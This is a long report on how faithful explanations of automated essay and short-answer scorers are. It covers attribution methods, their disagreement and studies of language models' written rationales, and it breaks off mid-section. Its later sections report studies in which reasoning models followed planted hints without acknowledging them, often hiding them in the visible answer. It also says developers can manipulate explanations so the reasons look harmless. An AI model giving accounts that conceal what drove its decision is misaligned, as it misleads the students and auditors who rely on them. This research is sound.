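Correcting one typo in an essay should not normally produce a completely different explanation. Researchers measure this kind of stability with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that any small edit can cause. If Φ(*x*) is the list of attributions for text *x*, δ is an edit and *s* is the largest edit allowed, it is

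max ‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*x*)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ *s*

In practice, researchers try a sample of edits. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used five edits, which changed the numbers that represent each word, so they did not correspond to changes a writer could make.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, an explanation that credited every essay's score to its opening sentence would never change. In the BERT experiment, max-sensitivity was 0.33 for the trained model and 0.28 after the researchers scrambled nearly all its layers, so the explanations became slightly more stable as the model lost what it had learned. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly. With the semicolon scorer, replacing one semicolon with a full stop lowers the score by one point, and the explanation should reflect that.

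The most direct test is to plant a feature whose role is known. A researcher could add an unusual phrase to half the training essays, raise those essays' scores by two points, train a scorer on the full set and see whether the explanations highlight the phrase. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a similar design with images of two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. The explanations highlighted the correct object, and guided backpropagation passed this time.

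The researcher must first confirm that the model learned to use the planted phrase, for instance by adding it to new essays and checking that their scores rise. A single phrase worth two points is much easier to find than a mixture of length, vocabulary and structure, so finding it is only modest evidence that a method can explain ordinary scores. If a method misses the phrase, that is a good reason to reject it.

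### Five explainers, five courses

When no test can show whether an explanation is faithful, an analyst may run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating the Explainers* for models that predict whether students will pass an online course. They used five courses from EPFL, a Swiss technical university: two in signal processing and one each in geomatics, urban planning and microcontrollers. They first excluded students who were almost certain to fail, judging by their assignments from the first two weeks, which left 19,805 of 75,992 students.

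For each course, the researchers trained a separate neural network on 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on videos and the delay before watching a lecture. The networks' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for passing and for failing students) was above 90 per cent in every course. They then explained the predictions for only 100 students per course, half of whom had passed, because some of the methods took 30 minutes per student.

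The five methods were LIME, two ways of estimating Shapley values (Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP), DiCE, and the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which finds features that must stay absent for the prediction to hold. The researchers converted all the results into importance scores from 0 to 1 and compared them in three ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the features. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.
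- Jensen-Shannon distance compares the scores themselves and is 0 when they are distributed identically.
- Principal component analysis condenses the hundreds of scores for each method and course into a single point on a chart, so that similar explanations lie close together.

On the chart, the points clustered by method rather than by course, so one method's explanations of two different courses tended to be more alike than two methods' explanations of the same course. The two SHAP methods nearly coincided, as they should, and DiCE was fairly close to them. CEM was further away, and LIME was furthest from the rest on both the other measures. Disagreement varied by course. In the microcontroller course, all the methods except LIME correlated strongly.

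In the first signal-processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features in total. Complete agreement would have given 5, and complete disagreement 25. LIME gave no importance to anything in the first half of the course, whereas CEM picked out behaviour in the first week. An instructor deciding when to contact struggling students could draw opposite conclusions from these two methods.

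Part of this gap arises because LIME gives weight to only a few features, while SHAP spreads small amounts over many. The conversion to importance scores also dropped the plus and minus signs from LIME and SHAP, so the comparison could not show whether they disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

Swamy and colleagues then compared the explanations with something closer to a correct answer, a map of which skills depended on which, supplied by the instructor of the first signal-processing course. They trained new models to predict assignment results in weeks 5 and 9. For week 5, LIME, Permutation SHAP and CEM all gave some importance to week 4, which taught prerequisite skills. For week 9, the prerequisites were taught in weeks 5 and 6. LIME missed them, and the other two methods identified them only in part.

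This check cannot establish faithfulness, because it compares the explanations with the curriculum rather than with the model. A model may predict week 9 well from what students did in week 8, and a faithful explanation would then leave out the prerequisites. The researchers acknowledge that their models may not have used the prerequisites.

### Does disagreement prove that an explanation is wrong?

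Disagreement is common outside education too. When Krishna and colleagues tried their six methods on a model that sorts news by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. But on images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of .90, when both used the same image segments as features. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, in 86 per cent of responses, people either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

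A disagreement between two explanation methods does not by itself reveal an error unless both are meant to measure the same thing. Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so if they differ with the same baseline and the same treatment of absent features, at least one estimate is inaccurate. LIME and SHAP measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such methods is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical conditions one wants an explanation to meet.

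Two explanations can both be correct even when they give the same feature opposite signs. In their later study of nine courses, Swamy and colleagues found two in which the number of quiz problems a student attempted was a sign of failure according to SHAP, but neutral or a sign of success according to LIME. Both could be right about a student who attempted few problems. Her SHAP value is negative because her low number reduces her predicted chance of passing compared with the average student. Her LIME weight is positive because attempting a few more would raise that chance. An instructor who saw only "quiz problems: negative" might wrongly advise her to do fewer.

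Whether explanations appear to agree also depends on the measure used. In the same study, each method's explanations were similar across courses when compared by the overlap between their top-ten lists, but mostly not when compared by rank correlation over all the features.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to interactions and correlations between features, and reduces it by dividing the data into regions where those interactions and correlations have little influence. In the invented admissions model, a strong essay counts for more alongside high grades, so methods can reasonably differ over its value for the whole pool. Among applicants with high grades, any reasonable method would value it at three points. *XALIGN* (2026) also treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model. That is sensible for an analyst with time to investigate, but it doesn't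 help a student who receives only one explanation.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful either. Two methods can make the same mistake if they both test the model on unnatural inputs. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Whoever controls a model or its explanations can manipulate them so that the reasons look harmless.

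A correct explanation may also tell its recipient very little. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. They proved that SHAP values, even when exact, do not do this for decision trees of unlimited depth but can do so for shallow trees. The proofs cover tabular data, not essays. They imply that a student whose prediction comes from tabular data cannot safely use exact SHAP values to infer how the model would treat her if her circumstances changed, unless she also knows that the model is fairly simple.

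## Are explanations of essay and short-answer scorers accurate?

Attributions for text scorers usually do better than random ones, but researchers have seldom tested them thoroughly, and in some studies they checked only whether the highlighted words looked sensible. Several studies suggest that essay length influences scores, even in scorers meant to judge style or grammar.

### From formulas to neural networks

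In 1966, Ellis Page proposed grading essays by computer, and for decades most scorers combined features that engineers had chosen. Neural scorers are much harder to inspect. Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, noted that few researchers had tried to interpret these scorers, even though common-sense tests could fool them.

Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, combined the two approaches by feeding readable features to a neural network. They used 1,567 stories about patience by American seventh-graders. Two people had rated the style of each story from 0 to 3, and the network learned to predict the sum of their ratings from 282 measures of language. SHAP then divided each predicted score among those measures.

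One study tested SHAP explanations of essay scores by switching off a random quarter of the features, 500 times for every essay, and noting whether the predicted score moved by more than 0.1 points. If it did, subtracting those features' SHAP values should have produced a similar change. With the best network, 73 per cent of the changes predicted from the explanations occurred, but the explanations predicted only 52 per cent of all the changes that occurred. With a threshold of 0.25 points, the figures rose to 79 and 75 per cent. The explanations did better than random ones throughout.

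The scorer was also weak. At best, it matched the human raters' scores for 55 per cent of the essays, while giving every essay the most common score would have matched 46 per cent. But explaining a weak scorer can still be useful if the explanation exposes its weaknesses. SHAP showed that the scorer raised the scores of essays with many sentence fragments and lowered the scores of essays with none. The scorer also gave a 3 to a very short, garbled essay that the human raters had given a 1. The grammar software had missed the direct object in "broke my finger", and the scorer raised the essay's score for its supposed lack of direct objects.

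Kumar and Boulanger also tried using the features to advise a student who kept repeating the same verbs. They estimated that using a different verb in every sentence would raise the predicted score from 3.47 to 3.65 if all the other features stayed the same. When they rewrote the essay with more varied verbs, the score rose to 3.98. The estimate was about a third of a point too low, presumably because the new verbs changed other features too.

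### Highlights that match a human marker's

Explanations of short-answer scores are easier to check than explanations of essay scores because a marker can underline the words that earned each point. In *根拠箇所に基づく自動採点結果の説明*, Sato, Funayama and colleagues (2022) used Japanese mock-exam answers that markers had underlined this way. They trained small neural networks on 33 scoring criteria, with 200 answers for each, and compared several ways of highlighting the important words.

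To measure plausibility, the researchers calculated how much the highlights overlapped with the markers' underlining. To measure faithfulness, they hid words in order of supposed importance until the predicted score changed. If the ranking is faithful, hiding only a few words should be enough to change the score.

| Highlighting method and training | Overlap with markers (1 is perfect) | Share of words hidden before the score changed |
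|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, model trained on scores only | .477 | .226 |
| Attention weights, also trained to match the underlining | .793 | .230 |
| Integrated gradients, model trained on scores only | .462 | .196 |
| Integrated gradients, also trained to match the underlining | .753 | .144 |
| Random, model trained on scores only | .356 | .590 |

Training the attention weights to match the underlining would have made the highlights look far better to an instructor, but it barely changed the result of the hiding test. Training the integrated gradients in the same way improved both the look of the highlights and the test result.

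One answer explained how two characters felt after a sports match. The attention weights highlighted much the same words as the marker, but 47 per cent of the words had to be hidden before the score changed. Integrated gradients highlighted the surrounding words, and hiding 12 per cent was enough to change the score. Sato and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to rely on words that often appear near a correct answer. The highlights from integrated gradients were less plausible but more useful here, because they revealed a possible fault in the scorer.

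Attention weights did far better than random rankings in this study, but they barely beat chance for the claim-checking model that DeYoung and colleagues tested. The faithfulness of attention weights evidently depends on the model and the task, so a university would have to test them on its own scorer.

Comparisons with human markers also assume that the markers underlined what determined the score. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined this assumption with 400 gradings of school stories by ten tutors. They concluded that the passages the tutors cited had little effect on scores reconstructed from their notes. But their formula gives every passage cited under a criterion the mark for that criterion and then takes the average, so removing three of four passages cited under the same criterion cannot change the result. The study therefore does not show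 whether tutors' citations reflect their reasons.

The published evidence on attributions for applicants' essays is mostly about plausibility. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) reports on the project Chalkbeat described, which covered seven characteristics. The researchers, including Louis Hickman, who leads Virginia Tech's team, trained language models to detect qualities such as leadership and teamwork in applicants' descriptions of their activities. The descriptions were up to 150 words long and came from applications submitted in 2008–09.

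They then used an attribution tool to list the words that most influenced each model. For the leadership model, the tool listed "president", "leader" and "captain". The researchers considered this reasonable evidence of face validity, meaning that the words look right for the quality. Judging that the words are plausible does not test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

The researchers also found that their model for prosocial purpose, the wish to help others, gave an extremely high score to a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter. A list of influential words would probably not have warned an admissions office about this, because "donated" and "children's" would look sensible on it.

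### Why matching human scores is not enough

Developers usually defend a scorer by showing that it agrees with human readers. That agreement is useful evidence, but it does not establish *construct validity*, meaning that the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

Human readers often give longer essays higher scores, so a program that only counts words could agree with them fairly well. The scorer that counts words and semicolons gives the 200-word food-bank essay a 9. If the applicant pasted her essay in twice, the 400 words and four semicolons would raise the score to 2 + 10 + 4 = 16. A human reader would not reward the repetition. But few applicants submit the same text twice, so comparing the program's scores with human scores on ordinary essays would not reveal this difference.

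Length is sometimes a legitimate factor in a score. Developing an argument takes space, so a score for supporting evidence should probably rise somewhat with length, but there is less reason for a grammar score to do so.

In Kumar and Boulanger's scorer, the number of words alone could raise the style score by up to 1.5 points or lower it by up to 1 point. These effects are large compared with the human scores' standard deviation of 1.1 points. Length also affected the score through the measure of lexical diversity, which was zero for any text of fewer than 42 words. A student whose explanation listed "low lexical diversity" might therefore have used varied words but written fewer than 42 of them.

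Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, tried to weaken the link between essay length and score before training. They built four scorers, for organisation, main idea, support and language, and selected the training essays so that long ones would not dominate the high scores. On new writing prompts, the predicted scores still correlated with word count, from .44 for language to .55 for support. The researchers call these correlations acceptably low. At these levels, differences in length could account for about 19 to 30 per cent of the variation in scores.

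They also looked inside the scorers for what they called implicit rubrics. They found groups of neurons that tended to be active together and checked whether their activity correlated with readable features, such as the number of paragraphs or the way one sentence supports another. Reassuringly, 41 per cent of the feature groups that matched the organisation scorer described the essay's rhetorical structure, compared with 23 per cent for the main-idea scorer. But all four scorers had neurons whose activity followed simple counts, the most important of which was probably the number of paragraphs.

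These findings rest on correlations, which the researchers did not follow up by altering essays or neurons. They counted a correlation of at least .2 as a match, but two measures correlated at .2 share only 4 per cent of their variation. Correlations can also mislead. Many of the neuron groups matched data on schools' ethnic make-up and poverty, which worried the researchers. They then noticed that some writing prompts came only from certain schools, and concluded that the neurons were more likely to reflect the essay's topic than the student's background.

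In applicants' essays, other proxies may matter more than length. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) reports this relationship in 60,000 undergraduate applications. A scorer could therefore agree with admissions readers partly by rewarding topics and phrasing that are more common among wealthy applicants. An attribution might list only words that seem reasonable to reward, without revealing their link to income.

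Lira and colleagues report better evidence about construct validity than their word lists provide. On average, the models' scores for one quality had almost no correlation with human ratings of the other qualities, so the models were not simply measuring how good an essay was overall. The scores differed little between demographic groups. They also slightly predicted graduation within six years. A randomly chosen graduate would score higher than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 56 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

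Agreement with human readers was a weak standard in this study, because two admissions officers' ratings of the same essays correlated at only .28 on average. The models' ratings correlated with the officers' at .60, perhaps because training on many officers averaged out differences between individuals. If readers disagree this much about what counts as perseverance or goal pursuit, a model can agree with them more than they agree with each other without measuring either quality well.

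### Rebuilding scores from 61 readable features

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026), from the testing company Pearson and the University of Iowa, is the most detailed recent study. Before using readable features to explain a scorer's behaviour, the researchers checked how well those features could reproduce its scores.

The researchers used three writing prompts for American students in Grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses to each. Human raters had scored every response on two traits: Expression, which covers development, organisation and style, and Conventions, which covers grammar, mechanics and usage. The researchers trained six models, one for each combination of prompt and trait. Each was a version of DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The models' agreement with the human scores ranged from about .78 to .89 on quadratic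 weighted kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The models were for research only and did not produce scores for students' reports.

A program then described each response with 61 features. Some were simple, such as average sentence length. Others were named after broader qualities of writing. "Response completeness" rises with the number of sentences and reaches its maximum at five, and "analytical sophistication" combines the use of academic and long words with sentence complexity.

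The researchers tried four ways to reproduce the DeBERTa scores from these features:

| Approach | What it did with the 61 features | R² across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Averaged them into six groups chosen in advance | .33–.57 |
| Hierarchical | Averaged them into three to ten clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 |
| Factor analysis | Reduced them to at most eight underlying factors | .43–.86 |
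| Random Forest | Used them individually in 100 decision trees | .81–.95 |

The Random Forest reproduced the scores best for all six models. The researchers tested it on responses held back from its training, but evaluated the other three approaches on the same responses they had fitted them to, which usually makes the results look better. However, the Random Forest kept the individual features, while the other approaches reduced them to ten numbers or fewer and then fitted a linear formula. An ordinary linear regression on all 61 features would have helped show whether the Random Forest gained more from keeping the individual features or from modelling how they interact. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that their results cannot separate these causes.

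Checking fidelity first was worthwhile because the surrogate based on the six theory-driven groups missed 43 to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. Teachers would probably find those groups the easiest to understand, but choosing them for that reason would have meant drawing conclusions from that surrogate.

The researchers next used SHAP to rank the features by their average effect on the Random Forest's predictions. "Cohesion strength" came first for all six models. The two traits shared 17 of their top 20 features for the first prompt, 15 for the second and 18 for the third. Two random lists of 20 from a set of 61 would share six or seven on average. The traits differed more in the weight given to each feature, with vocabulary counting for more in Expression, and clause length and sentence control in Conventions.

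This overlap does not necessarily show a fault. Students who organise their ideas well often write correct sentences too. If the human scores for the two traits rise and fall together, models trained on them will share features.

However, the leading features are less specific than their names suggest. Cohesion strength combines the overlap in words between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Response completeness, which was also consistently near the top, depends only on the number of sentences. A rough proxy for length was therefore prominent in the explanations of all six models, including the three that were supposed to score grammar and mechanics.

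It is hard to say how prominent a feature is, because several features contain the same information and SHAP divides the credit among them. The researchers' version of SHAP also ignores correlations between features, so it can test the Random Forest on impossible responses, such as one with the completeness of a single sentence and the cohesion strength of a long essay.

SHAP also describes the Random Forest rather than DeBERTa, and even a surrogate with an R² of .95 can give the wrong reasons for a score. The importance figures are averages over thousands of responses, so they do not explain any individual student's score.

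### Does a poor match with the rubric mean a poor scorer?

Hemenway and Wolfe then compared the leading features with the two rubrics. One researcher had listed in advance which features represented each part of each rubric. For every model, they took the 15 most important features and calculated what share of their total importance belonged to features on the relevant list. That share was 90 to 95 per cent for Expression but only 12 to 18 per cent for Conventions.

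Much of the gap may come from the lists of features that count as matches for each rubric, rather than from how well the two kinds of scorer follow their rubrics. Suppose two scorers have identical explanations, in which cohesion strength accounts for 60 per cent of the importance, precise vocabulary 30 per cent and sentence control 10 per cent. If the Expression list includes the first two features and the Conventions list only the third, the Expression scorer matches its rubric at 90 per cent and the Conventions scorer at 10 per cent. The real explanations were not identical, but they shared most of their leading features, and cohesion strength counted as a match for Expression.

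The figure for Expression is also high partly because the researchers designed several of the combined features with the rubrics in mind. The analytical sophistication feature counts words longer than eight letters and words from a set list, so a student could raise it by using such words without any analysis. A match of 95 per cent shows that someone could assign the leading features to parts of the rubric, but not that DeBERTa recognises good analysis.

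The low figure for Conventions has several possible causes. The DeBERTa models may use length and fluency as proxies for correct grammar. The list for Conventions may also have left out relevant features.

There is good reason to suspect the remaining possibility, that the features measured grammar badly. The count of grammar problems covered only certain kinds of disagreement between subject and verb. Another feature, "word-form consistency", is the share of words that appear in their dictionary form. In the correct sentence "She walks two dogs", both "walks" and "dogs" would lower it. If DeBERTa takes off points for misspellings and the surrogate has no good measure of spelling, the surrogate must use other features that tend to accompany correct spelling, and SHAP would credit those features instead.

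Hemenway and Wolfe say that their data cannot distinguish these causes, and that the low match does not show that the Conventions models are invalid. That seems right, but anyone with access to the models could learn more by editing the responses. They could first add spelling and agreement errors without changing the number of sentences, and then, in a separate test, remove correct sentences without adding errors. If the Conventions scores fell sharply after the first edit and hardly at all after the second, poor features or an incomplete list would be the likelier cause. The opposite result would suggest that the scorers rely on length. Both tests would use DeBERTa's own scores, so they would not depend on the surrogate.

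### Other recent studies

Few other studies from 2025 and 2026 test attributions for text scorers against the scorer itself. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of ratings of classroom transcripts, found SHAP more faithful than the reasons language models wrote. Hemenway and Wolfe also cite work by Wang and colleagues (2026) on how human and AI raters differ in the weight they give to grammar, vocabulary and content. Such comparisons can show that a scorer weights aspects of writing differently from human readers even when the overall scores are close.

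Miyata and Yokoi's *自動採点モデルにおける Attention層に着目した採点根拠の分析* used attention weights and SHAP values to study written exam answers. High-scoring answers contained more words related to the topic, and low-scoring ones contained more abstract words. The researchers concluded that the human markers and the model both focused on concreteness, vocabulary and spelling. Mizuno and Takeuchi's *解釈可能性の高い自動採点モデルを用いた小論文採点支援システムの構築* tried to separate an essay scorer's internal values into recognisable concepts. It identified concepts accurately but could not clearly establish how they related to the scores. A teacher could therefore learn that the model represents some quality of an essay, but not whether that quality affected the student's score.

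Attributions explain one answer at a time, which makes it hard to check a scorer against a rubric that applies to every answer. Asazuma, Funayama and colleagues, in *記述式答案採点モデルの採点基準に対する整合性の検証*, grouped similar attributions so that people could check a short-answer scorer without reading every explanation. But Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, concluded that the field still had no widely accepted way to make scoring interpretable in large real-world assessments.

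Studies of attributions for applicants' essays are especially scarce. Lira and colleagues studied them, but used applications from before students could use ChatGPT. Results from school essays may not apply to applicants' essays either. When an application sets a tight word limit, most essays will be similar in length, and many applicants have help with their grammar. Length and spelling may therefore affect scores less than in the school studies, while topic and family background could affect them more. An admissions office would need to test for those proxies on its own applicants' essays.

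## Does a language model's stated reason show why it gave a score?

Attributions come from a separate procedure, but a language model can also write a reason for its own score. It produces that reason as it produces any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. A reason such as "the essay lacks reflection" may therefore not match the calculation that produced a score of 5, and researchers have to test whether it does.

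### Before the score, after it, or as a list

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend only on the text before it. If a model scoring an essay writes "5" and then a paragraph of reasons, the paragraph cannot have influenced the score. It could still be accurate, just as an instructor can correctly explain a mark she gave an hour ago. If the model writes the paragraph first, the score can depend on it. But the essay is still part of the input, so the model may score the essay without using the paragraph.

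In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained a small model to score essays on traits such as organisation and word choice and to give a short rationale for each score. Its average agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was .711 when it gave the score first and .682 when it gave the rationale first. GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, also rated the score-first rationales as more coherent, accurate, complete and specific, even though they came after the score and so could not have affected it.

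A model's reasons may also not be the source of its score even when it writes them first. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, built a scorer that writes feedback before it gives any scores. But its instructions already include an estimate of the essay's overall quality, made by a smaller model that produces only a number. The feedback may therefore partly justify that estimate, and a student who read the feedback and then the score would see no sign of this.

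A model can also list the passages that decided the score. The list is less detailed than a paragraph of explanation, but an analyst can test it by deleting those passages and scoring the essay again. She can't test a reason like "The essay lacks a clear structure" this way, because it doesn't point to any text she could delete.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning omits something important by adding a cue that they know will influence some answers, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

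Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, still leave such things out. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. They acknowledged an influential hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Across all the models, the rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5 per cent, and was 53.9 per cent for suggestions from an authority.

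Both kinds of hint could also appear in grading. A university might ask a model to rescore an essay while the old score is still in its instructions, or it might show the model the human reader's score. The model could base its score on that number and then give a sensible explanation that refers only to the essay's structure.

It also matters which text people get to read. Many current models write a long reasoning text before the answer that the user sees. In Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the same 12 models chose the wrong answer that a hint pointed to in 10,506 cases. These are the shares in which each text contained words related to the hint:

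| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for an auditor who read the full reasoning. The models differed widely. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, although 93 per cent of its reasoning texts did.

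These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for unrelated reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. A model might also have chosen some of the wrong answers without any hint. In another comparison, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Answering multiple-choice questions with misleading hints is also very different from scoring essays. The experiments show that a fluent explanation can omit what changed the answer, but a university can't use them to determine how often its own scorer does this.

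### Do the reasons help anyone predict the model?

An explanation could miss some influences and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with planted cues are becoming less useful because the cues sway newer models less often. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. To test an essay scorer this way, an observer would read the model's stated reason for giving one essay a 5, then predict its score for a slightly different essay.

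They measured how often observers predicted correctly with and without the explanation, and divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The observers were five other language models. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes/no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

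This is good evidence that stated reasons carry information, though perhaps not much about the model's own workings. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, observers still got about nine-tenths of the benefit. A model's own explanation was better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from any sensible account of why someone would give that answer. Such an account would work well for a model that scores essays much as other models do, but badly for one with an unusual criterion, such as rewarding semicolons.

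Some explanations did much worse than the average, and between 5 and 15 per cent led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

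Researchers can also test whether a model can predict what would change its own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited text. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Telling the models to state the main reason for their original answer before editing made the explanations more plausible, because the edits fell more often on passages that people had marked as evidence. It also made them less faithful by this test, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

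A model could pass this test without self-knowledge, because it could turn a positive film review into a negative one just by imitating typical negative reviews. The test also used only film reviews and pairs of sentences, whose labels are easier to flip than an essay score. Still, a university could easily run the same check. It could ask its scorer for a small edit that would raise a 5 to a 6, make the edit and score the essay again.

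### SHAP against lists of sentences

*From Scoring to Explanations* comes closest to directly comparing attributions with language models' own explanations of rubric scores. It used 6,005 segments of transcripts from elementary mathematics lessons. An expert had rated each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback to students. The researchers trained eight relatives of BERT on most of these ratings and gave nine larger language models a few examples in their prompts. They tested all 17 models on 1,230 segments.

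SHAP ranked the sentences that mattered most to each trained model. The nine prompted models were asked separately to list the ten most influential sentences by number. SHAP's lists and the prompted models' lists had an average Jaccard similarity of .085, which is the number of shared sentences divided by the number of different sentences across both lists. For two lists of ten, this means they shared between one and two sentences on average. Two random lists of ten from a segment of 100 sentences would share one on average.

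The researchers then deleted the listed sentences one at a time, rescored the segment after each deletion, and concluded that SHAP was more faithful. They published average changes per deletion for all 17 models, and they also deleted random sentences for six of them. Multiplying by ten gives the approximate total fall in the score:

| Scoring model | Source of the list | Fall after deleting ten listed sentences | Fall after deleting ten random sentences |
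|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Among all 17 models, the score fell most for Qwen3 235B, a prompted model, when the sentences on its own list were deleted. The score from DeBERTa V3 large, the most accurate scorer, hardly changed when the sentences SHAP had picked for it were deleted. These figures are also net changes, and deleting a sentence that had lowered the score raises it. A list that correctly included both sentences that raised the score and sentences that lowered it could therefore produce a total near zero.

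There was also little for SHAP to explain, because the best scorer's scores barely varied. Their standard deviation was 0.16 points, compared with 1.13 for the experts' ratings, so SHAP was mostly explaining why one segment got a 4.1 and another a 4.2. The scorer's average error was 0.96 points, the same as if it had given every segment the same middling score, and its squared error was about 3 per cent lower than that of a constant guess. Of the nine prompted models, Mistral Small had the lowest average error, at 1.02 points, and the other eight ranged from 1.18 to 1.98.

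The bigger problem is that the researchers never ran SHAP on the prompted models. They compared SHAP's explanations of one set of scorers with lists explaining another set. If the two kinds of scorer rely on different sentences, their lists should differ, and the low overlap isn't evidence against either list.

One result does favour SHAP. Deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked highest for a trained model often changed the prompted models' scores by a large amount too, while deleting the sentences that the prompted models listed barely changed the trained models' scores. SHAP apparently found sentences that matter to several kinds of scorer. But the prompted models gave only sentence numbers, sometimes too few or invalid ones, and never wrote out their reasons, so the study is weak evidence about the written comments a student would receive.

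### Does a comment on grammar reflect a judgement of grammar?

Written rationales for essay scores usually go through the rubric one criterion at a time. A student who reads separate comments on grammar and vocabulary will assume that the model scored the two separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for such separate judgements inside 25 language models, using 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese college students.

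They took 26 of the best responses and had another language model make copies of each, damaging a single criterion in each copy, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each criterion, they computed the average difference between a scoring model's internal values for the originals and for the damaged copies. They could then add this difference, called the "grammar direction" in the case of grammar, to the model's internal values while it scored a response. If the model judges grammar separately from the other criteria, adding the grammar direction to a response with damaged grammar should restore more of the score than adding the vocabulary direction.

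Which direction the researchers added made almost no difference. The matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2 per cent of the whole effect. Yet the directions for different criteria were clearly distinct in the two longer writing tasks, so the models did not simply fail to distinguish the criteria. Among the directions that the researchers could measure most reliably, the advantage of matching rose to only about 8 per cent.

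Huang and colleagues suggest that the models have one shared control over the score rather than six separate ones. They add that this may imitate human raters, whose overall impression of an essay tends to influence their marks for each criterion. But the outcome was one overall score, so separate controls could also explain the result. Suppose a scorer marks each criterion separately and adds up the marks. If a response has 2 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary, raising either mark by one point raises the total by one point. Such a scorer would react about equally to both directions unless it had little room left to reward vocabulary that was already good. Testing separate marks for each criterion would help distinguish between these explanations.

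The models were also small (at most about 10 billion weights), and nobody had tuned them to follow instructions or score essays. Their scores agreed only modestly with human scores (median correlation .41), although the result was much the same in the seven models that agreed best. Each direction came from 5 to 12 pairs of responses. None of the models wrote a rationale, so the evidence about rationales is indirect. Still, it gives an instructor a reason to doubt that a rationale such as "you lost a point for grammar" describes a separate step in the scoring.

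### Asking for a reason can change the decision

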